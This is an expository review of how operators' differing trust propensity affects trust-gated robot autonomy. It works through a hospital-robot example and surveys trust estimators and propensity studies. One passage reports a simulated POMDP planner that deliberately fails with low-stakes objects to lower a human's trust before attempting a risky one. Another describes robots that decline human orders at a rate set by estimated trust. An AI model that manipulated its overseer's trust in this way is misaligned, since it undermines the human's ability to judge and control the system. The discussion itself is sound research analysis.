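# How operators' differing tendency to trust affects autonomy that is allocated by trust

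## What trust-gated autonomy is and why the operator's disposition matters

Trust-gated autonomy gives a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software more freedom to act on its own when its operator seems to trust it, and less when the operator does not. A trust estimator infers the operator's trust from ratings, behaviour, physiological signals or the system's record of successes and failures. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system may act without asking; otherwise, the operator approves each step or does the job by hand. A scheme can also have more than two grades of autonomy.

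Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines between wards, and Anna and Ben supervise it on alternate days. Both have watched the same hundred deliveries, ninety of them correct. When the hospital asks them to rate their trust in the robot from 0 to 100, Anna answers 80 and Ben answers 60. The hospital lets the robot act alone only when the supervisor's rating is above a threshold of 65. So on Anna's days it rides the lifts and chooses its corridors alone, and on Ben's days it stops at every door and waits for him.

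The robot is the same on both days, but Ben may already have been slow to trust machines in general before he worked with this one. That general tendency is his trust propensity. The operator offset is how far one operator's trust is above or below the average operator's, for the same system and the same experience of it. If the average operator would rate this robot at 70, Anna's offset is +10 and Ben's is −10, and that 20-point difference determines whether the robot works alone.

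*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* calls differences between individuals critical to trust in automation. Because of these differences, gating autonomy on trust can give different results from gating it on competence. According to the same paper, early theories held that trust varied directly with the competence a system demonstrated, in which case a gate on trust would just be an indirect gate on competence.

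### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a human, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control take the place of trust. Ben would not need to trust the robot if he knew it never went wrong, or if a lost delivery had no consequences for anyone.

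Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See sort out the disagreement with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, the behaviour of letting the system act or accepting its output.

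Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which an operator with a very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant without trusting it.

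Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, note that nobody can observe the level of trust directly, only its behavioural outcomes, such as reliance. A trust estimator therefore has to infer it. Suppose that Ben has three phones ringing and waves the robot through door after door because he can't spare the attention. His trust hasn't changed, but an estimator that counts his interventions would rate it higher than before, and the gate might open as a result.

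Reliability is the share of cases in which the system performs correctly, measured independently of the operator. For the hospital robot, it is an estimated 90 per cent, based on a hundred deliveries. (Lee and See refer more broadly to the automation's capabilities, which are harder to count.) A test in which nobody intervenes measures reliability better than a log from ordinary working days, because an operator who keeps intervening changes which deliveries the robot finishes.

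Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which leads to disuse. Their examples of misuse include pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to intervene as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. More trust is therefore not in itself an improvement. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) states that users can base their trust on adequate expectations of a system only if they assess its trustworthiness accurately.

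We can't tell from their ratings alone whether Anna or Ben is better calibrated. Anna's trust rating of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that she expects 80 correct deliveries in 100, and Ben may trust the robot about as much as she does but give lower ratings. To call either of them miscalibrated, we would first have to decide what rating a 90 per cent reliable robot deserves. Walker and colleagues observe that researchers on automated driving assess calibration more often by judgement than by objective measurement, and they think judgement tells them more about why people use automation. That may be right for understanding drivers, but a scheme that compares a rating with a threshold works only if the rating has a definite meaning.

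Lee and See also separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. An operator whose trust has poor resolution might rate a good robot correctly, then give it nearly the same rating after it has become much worse, so a gate that depended on those ratings would stay open.

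### Three layers of trust

In *Trust in automation*, an influential review of 127 studies from 101 papers, Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide the variation in people's trust into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust, or trust propensity, is a person's general tendency to trust automation, regardless of the context or the particular system. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, trace the idea to earlier work on trust between people in organisations, where propensity meant a readiness to trust regardless of whom; Hoff and Bashir narrowed it to machines. In Hoff and Bashir's model, dispositional trust is shaped by age, gender, culture and personality, and stays relatively stable. Age and culture influence the disposition but are not the same as it, so two people of the same age from the same town can have very different propensities.

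Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on the operator's own mood, attention, self-confidence and expertise in the job the machine is doing.

Learned trust rests on knowledge and experience of the system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, describes two kinds. Initial learned trust is what the operator has before using the system, based on similar systems, the brand's reputation or some insight into the technology. Dynamic learned trust develops during use.

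Expertise can therefore belong to more than one layer of the model. If Ben trained as a pharmacist, that knowledge belongs to the situational layer, while five years with another manufacturer's robots would contribute to his initial learned trust. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) accordingly lists expertise and prior experience together, as situational and learned factors. The boundary of culture is also unclear, because Lee and See extend the term to groups of workers with shared experience, such as pilots who are used to automation, and much of what distinguishes such a group looks like what Hoff and Bashir call learned trust.

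Walker and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the model doesn't clearly separate situational from learned trust and that researchers end up using the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to distinguish expectations, which include dispositional and initial learned trust, from calibration, which covers everything that comes from using the specific system in different situations. This division is useful for trust-gated autonomy because an estimate of the operator's trust can reflect only expectations before the robot first moves.

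*Do you still trust me?*, by Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, reports that in Hoff and Bashir's account, an operator's disposition to trust has its greatest influence on learned trust before the operator interacts with the automation. A trust gate might therefore depend at first on the operator's disposition and later on the machine's performance. But the operator has to see the machine at work for this to happen, and a robot that stops at every door gives Ben little evidence of how it would manage alone. Lee and See add that individual differences affect how people interpret new information as well as where their trust begins. Treating disposition as a constant offset is therefore a simplification, because Ben might start lower than Anna and also draw different conclusions from the same failure.

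### Two meanings of "confound"

The operator's disposition confounds trust with reliability in a loose sense but not in the strict sense, and the difference affects what a designer should do about it.

Strictly, a confounder distorts an estimate of the effect of one thing on another. The standard case is a common cause. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, give the example of smoking in a study of obesity and heart disease. Smoking is associated with lower body weight and also causes heart disease, so leaving it out of the analysis biases the estimated effect of obesity. The formal definition is less settled. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject the traditional definition of a confounder as a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, because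 adjusting for such a variable sometimes creates bias instead of removing it. They propose that a confounder is a variable, fixed before the supposed cause, that belongs to some set of variables sufficient to remove the confounding, where the set would no longer be sufficient if any member were dropped.

Now apply this to the hospital. Reliability influences trust. Disposition influences trust too. But Ben's wariness does not make the robot drop medicines, so disposition is not a common cause of reliability and trust. It is a second cause of trust:

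reliability → trust ← disposition

If the hospital assigned operators to robots at random, it could estimate the average effect of reliability on trust without adjusting for disposition, because wary and trusting operators would balance out over enough people. But inferring a robot's reliability from one operator's trust is harder, because disposition also affects that trust. Ben's trust of 60 could mean that the robot is mediocre or that Ben is wary. A gate that uses one operator's trust at a time cannot average out these differences in disposition.

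Franklin and colleagues call a variable with two or more causes a collider, and trust is one in this diagram. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains that selecting on a collider can create an association between its causes even when the wider population has none. This can happen when an analyst looks only at the cases in which the gate opened. Ben lets only very good robots work alone, while Anna also lets middling ones do so. Records of autonomous work would then tend to show more errors under trusting operators, and a careless analyst might conclude that trusting operators make robots worse.

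Disposition can become a confounder in the strict sense at another point, when a designer trains the estimator on the link between trust and reliance. Suppose that the designer collects trust ratings from many operators, together with how often each of them left the robot alone, and fits a curve of reliance against trust. A trusting disposition raises the ratings. It may also raise reliance by a route of its own, if people like Anna hand work over to any machine out of habit, whatever they think of this one. Gibson and colleagues say that disposition affects how far people rely on automation, and Lee and See warn that individual differences may influence reliance in ways not directly related to the automation's characteristics. Where such a separate route exists, disposition is a common cause of both variables:

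trust ← disposition → reliance

The fitted curve then mixes the effect of trusting this robot with the effect of being a certain kind of person, and it comes out too steep. If Ben's trust drops sharply after a bad delivery but he steps in only slightly more often, someone who infers his trust from the steep curve will conclude that it has hardly changed. Disposition can confound the training in this way, but it doesn't if it affects reliance only through trust in this robot.

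The designer needs an estimate of each operator's offset to correct for contamination, or else evidence about the robot that doesn't come from the operator. If there is strict confounding, the designer has to account for disposition while fitting the curve, for instance by comparing each operator with themselves over time.

### Operator or system

This doesn't show that trust-gated schemes go wrong in practice, which depends on whether autonomy varies more with the operator or with the system. We can illustrate the comparison by adding a second robot to the hospital, one that gets only 75 in 100 deliveries right, and having both operators work with both robots. The numbers are hypothetical, and the threshold is still 65.

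| | Robot with 90% reliability | Robot with 75% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | trust 80, acts alone | trust 70, acts alone |
| Ben | trust 60, asks first | trust 50, asks first |

Anna and Ben both notice that the second robot is worse and trust it ten points less, so their trust responds to reliability as it should. Yet autonomy depends entirely on the operator, so the worse robot works alone under Anna while the better one waits for Ben. If trust had differed by forty points between the robots and by five between the operators, the same rule would have allocated autonomy according to the robots' quality.

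How much the operator's disposition affects autonomy depends on the threshold as well as the size of the offsets, because the threshold turns a graded attitude into a yes or no. With a threshold of 40, the robot would act alone in all four combinations, and the twenty-point difference between Anna and Ben would have no effect. The effect also depends on how much the robots differ in reliability. In a fleet where every robot is nearly equally reliable, almost any variation in autonomy will come from the operators.

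Variation between operators isn't always a mistake, either. If Ben rates the robot low because he knows as a pharmacist which deliveries are easy to mix up, his rating may contain information that a hundred routine deliveries didn't. If he rates it low only because he rates every machine low, his rating contains no information about this robot, but the gate treats both cases alike. Even plain wariness may deserve some weight in practice, because an operator who distrusts a robot may keep overriding it whatever the scheme permits. That is a reason to limit a good robot's autonomy when Ben is the operator, but a much weaker reason to give a poor robot more autonomy when Anna is.

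## How a system sets its autonomy from the operator's trust

A trust-gated scheme runs in a loop. The operator gives a rating or presses a stop button, or the robot adds another success or failure to its record, and the trust estimator turns these signals into a number. An allocation rule converts the number into a level of autonomy. The robot works at that level while the operator watches, and what the operator sees changes their trust, which affects the next signal:

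signal → trust estimator → allocation rule → level of autonomy → new experience → new trust

The hospital uses the simplest allocation rule. If T is the estimated trust and τ is the threshold, then:

T > τ: the robot acts alone

T ≤ τ: the robot asks first

Under a graded rule, autonomy rises in proportion to estimated trust:

autonomy = k × T

With k = 0.01, Anna's rating of 80 gives the robot an autonomy of 0.8 and Ben's 60 gives it 0.6. The designer has to decide what these numbers represent, such as the share of doors that the robot goes through without asking, or the weight of the robot's own steering when the software blends it with the operator's. A graded rule removes the jump at the threshold, where a one-point difference in rating can change the robot's level of autonomy. It also makes any difference in ratings change the autonomy, even when both ratings are above a low threshold.

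The level of autonomy determines what the operator gets to see. Suppose Anna starts with a trust of 75 in a new robot and Ben with 60, and the robot stops at every door when trust is below 65. Each delivery it completes alone adds one point of trust, each failure alone takes away five, and deliveries with stops change nothing. A robot that is 90 per cent reliable then gains an average of 0.4 points per solo delivery (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5). After fifty deliveries Anna will be at about 95, unless a run of early failures takes her below the threshold, and Ben will still be at 60. The gap has grown from 15 points to 35, although both would respond to the same evidence in the same way.

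### Whose trust is the estimate about?

How much the scheme responds to the individual operator depends mainly on the estimator's inputs. Some estimators compute "trust" from the robot's own performance. After the same hundred deliveries, such an estimator would give Anna and Ben the same score, because its formula uses no data about either of them. Other estimators infer trust from what the operator reports or does, so their estimates can differ between two people who watched the same robot do the same things.

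Wang (2018), in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*, separates subjective trust from objective trust, also called trustworthiness. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, relates the two by explaining that people with different personalities may form different opinions of a robot after the same sequence of interactions. Removing those differences between people arguably leaves an objective assessment of the robot's trustworthiness. This assessment is closer to a running estimate of reliability than to trust in the sense of an operator's attitude.

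An operator's disposition to trust can still influence a score computed from the robot's performance, because the operator's interventions affect the robot's record. If a designer tunes the formula to match people's trust ratings, the formula also includes those people's average disposition, but not the difference between Anna's and Ben's.

Some estimators combine evidence from the robot with evidence from the operator. In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha adapt a robot's behaviour with an inverse trust metric, the robot's estimate of how far its operator trusts it. Such a metric can count completed tasks and failures, which come mostly from the robot, as well as interruptions, which come from the operator.

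### Trust computed from performance

Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, propose a scheme for robots that can run under manual or autonomous control. An operator choosing between them unaided has to weigh trust in the robot against self-confidence, which here means the belief that they could do the job well themselves. The scheme computes trust and self-confidence and uses them to allocate control.

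According to their abstract, the scheme rests on "objective and unbiased measures" of the human-robot team. This wording suggests that it uses measured performance, the robot's for trust and the operator's for self-confidence, rather than questionnaires. If so, Ben's general wariness does not directly enter the calculation, but his skill does. Suppose the medicine robot gets 90 per cent of deliveries right on its own, while Anna gets 85 per cent right when she steers it by hand and Ben gets 95. A rule that compares the robot's score with the operator's would let the robot work alone for Anna and give Ben control. The operators would again get different autonomy from the same robot, but this time because of how well the job gets done.

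Wang lists this model among the time-series models of trust, in which each new value depends on earlier values as well as on recent events. The score of a robot that has just started to fail may therefore still partly reflect its earlier successes.

Saeidi and Wang designed experiments to test whether the scheme can capture how people allocate autonomy, and they report that it can. This is slightly at odds with "unbiased", because a model that reproduces people's choices must include some of their habits. Saeidi and Wang treat those habits as something to correct. They add an algorithm to help the person adapt gradually to an allocation that gives better overall performance. It uses nonlinear model predictive control, a method that simulates possible courses of action, carries out the first step of the best one and then repeats the calculation. So in this part of the scheme the operator adjusts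 to the system, but the evidence comes from simulations, which can't establish whether someone like Ben would do so.

### Trust inferred from interventions

In *Trust-driven interactive visual navigation for autonomous robots*, Xu and Dudek (2012) infer trust from the interactions between a person and a robot that navigates by camera. Their model estimates how closely the robot's performance matches the person's expectations for the task, and the system uses this estimate to adjust the robot's autonomous behaviour as it works. They evaluated the system in controlled user experiments and demonstrated it in the field on an aerial robot.

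This scheme bases trust on the operator's expectations, so the trust level depends on who is supervising. The same flight along a coastline may satisfy one supervisor and disappoint a stricter one, and the model would then assign the robot two different levels of trust.

Xu's thesis describes the arrangement in more detail. A human supervisor watches the robot steer itself and can take over at any moment, and the human's commands always override the robot's. The system estimates the supervisor's trust from signals that include these takeovers, praise or criticism of the robot's actions, and statements of how much the supervisor trusts it. The thesis's own trust model, OPTIMo, uses parameters fitted to the individual supervisor. When estimated trust falls, the robot adjusts its speed and steering to be more conservative, but its formal permission to move stays the same.

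A takeover is an ambiguous sign of lost trust. According to Xu, supervisors intervene when the robot performs badly, when it has reached a limit of its programming and needs help, or when they want to show it a different task. An estimator that treated all takeovers alike would record a loss of trust even when the supervisor had only changed plans or simply enjoyed steering.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) handle interventions more explicitly. Their robot clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the human can do nothing or move the object instead. The team scores 1 point when the robot successfully moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot drops the object, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for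 the glass. An intervention scores zero.

The robot chooses its moves with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, so the robot doesn't need the whole history. The robot has full information about the objects left on the table but can't observe the human's trust. It keeps a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7 and revises these probabilities after each move. It then picks the action with the best expected score over the whole task. This action sometimes gains few points itself but reveals or changes the human's trust.

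To build the model, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust before the task and after every move. One part of the model describes how trust changes:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on what has just happened. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the human intervened, trust stayed the same or dropped slightly, so a wary operator who keeps intervening can stay at a low level of trust.

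The other part links trust to behaviour. Higher trust raises b, the human's belief that the robot will succeed with the object, and the chance that the human stays put is:

P(stay put) = S(b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure)

Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability. For the glass, the sum in brackets is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above 0.75. Putting two made-up beliefs into the formula shows how much an observer can learn from each object:

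| Object | Chance of staying put if b = 0.9 | Chance of staying put if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 71% | 65% |
| Can | 80% | 40% |
| Glass | 86% | 14% |

People reveal a lot about their trust when they let the robot take the glass, but hardly anything when they let it take a bottle, because dropping a bottle does no harm.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a "myopic" one that ignored changes in trust and went for the most valuable object first. In the online experiment, 101 participants had the trust-based robot and 100 had the myopic one. Another 20 people worked with a real robot, ten in each group. The trust-based robot moved the bottles first and the wine glass only once estimated trust was high. Its teams scored significantly better in both experiments. Online, participants with the trust-based robot intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less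 often on the glass than those with the myopic one. In the real-robot experiment, they never intervened on the can and intervened 71 per cent less often on the glass.

These results show that starting with low-risk objects helps. They are weaker evidence that estimating each person's trust helps, because a robot told to always take the safest objects first would have followed much the same order without any trust model. The robot also succeeded every time, and average trust developed similarly in the two groups.

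The scheme is designed to read trust from the operator's behaviour. The robot had no access to the participants' questionnaire answers, but it lowered its estimate of their trust when they intervened. During the first three moves, however, the operator's behaviour carried so little information that the estimate must have risen mainly because the robot kept succeeding. Until the robot reached for the can, its estimates for two people with quite different dispositions to trust could have been almost the same.

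The model also used one set of coefficients for all users. It predicted behaviour slightly better than a version without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, where closer to zero is better), but it had at least three more coefficients to fit the data with. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both versions to the large variance among users.

Disposition has a bigger effect when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues computed what the planner would do if the robot had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass, earned less for the bottles and could fail on purpose. In this case, the robot reaches for the can first to test the human's trust. If the human intervenes, trust is probably low already, and the robot can go on to the glass, expecting the human to intervene again. If the human doesn't intervene, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower trust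 before it tries the glass. In ten thousand simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. However, it treats operators differently based on a single choice, so if a ringing phone kept an operator from intervening at the can, the robot would drop the bottles unnecessarily.

### Trust inferred from commands

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) deals with remote operators, whose only signal of trust may be a log of their commands and when they sent them. In the paper's simulated rescue game, a human and two robots search earthquake-damaged buildings for victims. One building has a gas leak that may cause an explosion and that only the robots can detect. The human can ask a robot what it is doing or order it to go to a particular building.

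If the order conflicts with the robot's own plan, the robot either obeys or declines. Li and Zhang define autonomy by this choice:

autonomy = 1 − probability of obeying a conflicting order

In stable periods, the system follows the graded rule, setting its autonomy in proportion to the operator's estimated trust. A robot with an autonomy of 0.8 would decline four out of five conflicting orders.

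Their estimator uses a relational event model, which predicts how often one member of a team sends a message to another:

message rate = baseline × exp(θ₁ × inertia + θ₂ × reciprocity + θ₃ × command + θ₄ × trust)

Inertia is the tendency to keep contacting the same team member, reciprocity is the tendency to answer messages, and the command term marks whether the sender is human. The weights θ measure how strongly each factor affects the rate. Once Li and Zhang have the weights, they use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each trust level is, given the commands an operator sent during a short interval. These probabilities are the starting point for the next interval.

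To find the weights, Li and Zhang had each participant practise with one robot of high autonomy (0.9) and one of low autonomy (0.1), then rate their trust in each from 1 to 10. Because the weights come from that person's own data, the estimator can allow for someone who sends many questions even when they are content. But it learns how those questions relate to trust from the person's ratings, so if Ben gives every machine low marks, it will learn to predict low marks from his commands. Fitting the model to Ben therefore corrects for how he gives commands but not for how he rates. Of the four schemes, this one is the most clearly operator-read.

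Li and Zhang think a robot should both match its autonomy to the operator's trust and try to raise that trust, because low trust can lead to micromanagement. Their robots try to raise trust at the start of the work or after an event that damages it, for example by explaining a decision or asking for confirmation before going against an order.

In a test, 16 college students played with both the full scheme and a baseline version in which each robot's autonomy stayed fixed at a level set by the trust rating from the practice phase. With the full scheme, teams finished almost every game without an explosion, significantly more often than with the baseline, and the students sent fewer commands. Successful games took about as long in both versions. All 16 students preferred the full scheme, although two said people should still be able to override the robots manually.

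The baseline sets the robot's autonomy from the operator's trust but never updates its trust estimate. Li and Zhang observed that people tended to start with little trust in the robots. A robot tied to a low first rating will mostly obey, even if it has detected gas and the human is sending it somewhere else. The baseline's lower success rate suggests that fixing a robot's autonomy on a first impression can make the task more likely to fail. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from updating the estimate, because the full scheme also added explanations.

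### Where the operator's traits enter

A person's traits can affect the robot's autonomy through their starting trust, the rate at which they update it, the way they express it, and a threshold that everyone shares. A simple model shows why it matters which of these is responsible. Suppose that operators see the robot work alone whatever they think of it, and that after each delivery:

new trust = old trust + r × (outcome − old trust)

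The outcome is 100 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r is how quickly the operator updates their trust. With a robot that is 90 per cent reliable, average trust moves towards 90 wherever it starts.

In this model, starting trust therefore loses its influence as experience accumulates. In a real scheme it may not, because allocating autonomy by trust can keep the operator from getting the experience that would correct it. The designer's choice of starting estimate also matters. Chen and colleagues' robot had no access to the questionnaire, so its starting estimate used no information about the individual operator, whereas Li and Zhang can start with the operator's own rating.

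The rate of updating determines how soon trust reaches 90 and how much it fluctuates on the way. If an operator updates at the same rate after successes and failures, trust settles around 90 on average, whatever the rate. If failures count three times as much as successes, trust settles around 75 instead, because at that level the frequent small gains balance the rare large losses. Chen and colleagues' equation allows successes and failures to have different effects, but assumes these effects are the same for everyone.

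The signal depends on how the operator expresses trust as well as how much trust he has. Ben might trust the robot at 75 but write down 60, or he might step in at a doorway out of impatience rather than distrust. More experience with the robot won't necessarily change either habit. A score computed from performance avoids this problem because it doesn't need Ben to express anything.

A shared threshold can suit one operator but not another, even when the estimator is perfect. Two operators may both trust the robot at 70, but one is happy to let it work alone while the other would want their trust to reach 85 first. With a threshold of 65, the robot works alone for both, and the second operator gets more autonomy than they would have chosen. The graded rule has no threshold, but it has the same problem if everyone shares the same k.

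## General tendency to trust machines

Trust propensity would matter little to a trust gate if it changed operators' initial trust by only a point or two, or if the effect wore off within a shift. Researchers now have a fair idea of how large the effect is but know much less about how long it lasts.

### How researchers measure propensity

Researchers usually measure this tendency by asking people how far they agree with general statements about machines, then averaging the answers. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus et al., 2021) used four items from the Propensity to Trust Scale, including "I usually trust automated technology until there is a reason not to." The original items refer to "machines". Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has a separate part for propensity, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Other parts ask people about the particular system they are using, with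 statements such as "I trust the system".

If Ben fills in the propensity items before he meets the hospital's robot, his answers can't reflect anything the robot has done, but they can reflect bad experiences with other machines, such as ticket machines and satnavs that failed. Miller and colleagues treat propensity as partly the product of a person's history with technology, so it is stable but not inborn.

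Some scales that go by this name measure trust in people rather than a tendency to trust machines, and someone can trust people without trusting software. The dispositional trust scale that Pearson et al. (2016) credit to Merritt and Ilgen's *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008) includes the item "I believe in human goodness", and Gibson and colleagues used a scale with items about experts and salespeople.

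Other scales measure trust in one particular system. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes the Human-Computer Trust Scale as a measure of propensity, but its participants watched a short video about police facial recognition or paying by face, then rated that technology's competence, good intentions and risks. In the terms used for the hospital, these ratings are closer to initial learned trust.

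Gibson and colleagues mention research in which propensity items closer to the situation at hand predicted trust better than general ones, which is a reason to make the questions more specific. But the closer the items are to the robot itself, the less they show about how Ben would respond to a different robot. If he gives low marks to "hospital delivery robots", he might be wary of machines in general, or he might have read about a bad delivery robot.

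### Personality and the expectation of perfection

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. None of them is about machines. If they predicted trust in robots well, a hospital could estimate an operator's offset from an ordinary personality test, but there is little evidence that they do.

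Elson, Merino and Derrick (2021), in *Decision-making with a Humanoid Robot Partner*, had about a hundred students work with Pepper, a humanoid robot, on a desert survival exercise. The students ranked salvaged items by usefulness and could ask the robot for advice. They believed they would lose their course credit if they scored badly, so they had something at stake. Openness had a correlation of −0.276 with trust in the robot. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Because the personality items ran from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", Elson and colleagues take the minus sign to mean that more open students trusted the robot more. This reading is correct only if higher numbers on the trust scale meant more trust.

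Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness had correlations within 0.05 of zero, but *Trusting Robocop* cites research in which extraversion correlated with trust in automation, particularly early on. When studies test several traits on modest samples, a trait will sometimes look important by chance, so these results are a weak basis for design.

Elson and colleagues also measured propensity to trust, and found that its correlation with trust in the robot was only 0.168. Their p-value of 0.050 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.10. They conclude that openness predicts trust better than propensity does. But their propensity scale measured trust in other people, with items such as whether others are out for themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that openness predicts trust better than a tendency to trust machines does.

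The belief that automation should be nearly perfect is also distinct from a general propensity to trust machines, and the two need not go together. *Trusting Robocop* calls this belief the "perfect automation schema" and describes it as a trait-based belief about how automated systems perform. Anna could be inclined to trust any machine while expecting it to make occasional mistakes, whereas Ben could believe that machines hardly ever go wrong and still dislike handing things over to them.

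The difference should show when the machine fails, because people who expected perfection will be more disappointed. Gibson and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 49 students, who lent money to a partner that later broke its promises. The partner was a person for some students and a small humanoid robot for others. If the students had thought the robot infallible, their trust in it should have fallen more steeply than trust in the human partner, but the declines did not differ significantly. However, Gibson and colleagues had told the students in advance that the robot acted to preserve itself, which may have prepared them for its selfishness. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly each student believed in perfect automation, so the result doesn't show whether trust falls more steeply among people who hold that belief.

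### How far propensity moves first impressions

The clearest measurement comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults do three tasks online with what appeared to be a single AI system: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In fact the researchers had scripted the system's answers, so that it was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. (The grammar task was to judge whether a sentence was correct or incorrect, so 30 per cent is worse than tossing a coin.)

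Each participant did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. Before the first round of a task, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Then they saw the AI's answer next to the correct one and gave a new estimate.

Each extra point of propensity to trust, on Körber's scale from 1 to 5, was associated with a first estimate of the AI's accuracy 8.4 points higher, with a margin of error from about 6 to 11. The difference fell only to 7.3 when Biswas and colleagues also allowed for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking hard. So someone who scores 4 would start about 17 points above someone who scores 2, before either has seen the AI do the task. If trust ratings moved one for one with estimates of accuracy, which are not the same thing, that difference would account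 for most of the 20-point gap between Anna and Ben.

Biswas and colleagues describe these first estimates as made "before any feedback", but participants had already watched the AI succeed and fail at something else before making their second and third. The analysis covered 720 estimates, three per person. The 8.4-point effect is therefore an average over people new to the AI and people new only to the task. The effect might have been larger at the first task and smaller by the third, or it might have stayed the same.

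### How quickly evidence replaces the first impression

Biswas and colleagues compared each change in a participant's estimate with the change that Bayes' theorem would require. The required change depends on how firmly the participant holds their first belief. To find out how firmly, the researchers asked participants what they would think if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong.

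Suppose a participant starts at 60 and says that they would go up to 64 after a correct answer and down to 54 after a wrong one. These replies fit someone whose first belief carries as much weight as nine answers already seen. Call this weight n₀. After the t-th answer, the required change is:

Bayesian step = (outcome − Bayesian belief so far) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the first step is (100 − 60)/(9 + 1) = +4 after a correct answer and (0 − 60)/(9 + 1) = −6 after a wrong one, as the participant predicted.

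On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian prediction. The estimate was 0.52 of the Bayesian step under the strictest checks on the replies, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser ones. Since the benchmark was based on participants' own replies, they changed their minds less than those replies implied. But part of the shortfall may be an artefact, because hypothetical questions like these produce noisy answers, and noise in the predicted step makes the fitted relationship look weaker than it is.

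Slow updating makes a difference in propensity last longer. Suppose two people start at 80 and 60, each with an n₀ of 9, and see the same ten answers. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to about 9 if they followed Bayes' theorem, but only to about 15 if they took half steps.

Participants also seemed to carry their beliefs from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher in one task was associated with a first estimate about 3 points higher in the next, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as spillover, in which people form a general impression of the AI and use it for tasks where it doesn't apply.

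But another explanation is that a person who thinks well of machines will tend to end one task with a high estimate and begin the next with a high one, even if nothing carries over. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, which removes stable differences between people, the 3 points fell to 0.4 and were no longer significant. This comparison probably underestimates any carry-over, because it uses only two transitions per person, and an unusually high first estimate in the second task tends to raise the final estimate in that task, which is then the predictor for the third.

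The random order of the tasks offers a better test, because chance decided who had just seen the AI perform well or badly. When the AI had been 10 percentage points more accurate on the previous task, people began the next one about 0.9 points higher. Coming from the picture task instead of the grammar task would therefore add about 5 points. This suggests some spillover between tasks, but much of the larger correlation may reflect differences between people.

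### From propensity to delegation

Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate. Estimating its accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 20 per cent. Confidence in their own ability made them less likely to delegate. If the tendency to trust affected reliance only through beliefs about the AI's accuracy, measuring that tendency would add no information to a scheme that already measured the operator's current belief.

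Among participants with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, each extra point of propensity to trust still raised the odds of delegating by about a third. This is what one would expect if propensity affects reliance separately from that belief, which would make it a confounder in the strict sense when a designer trains an estimator.

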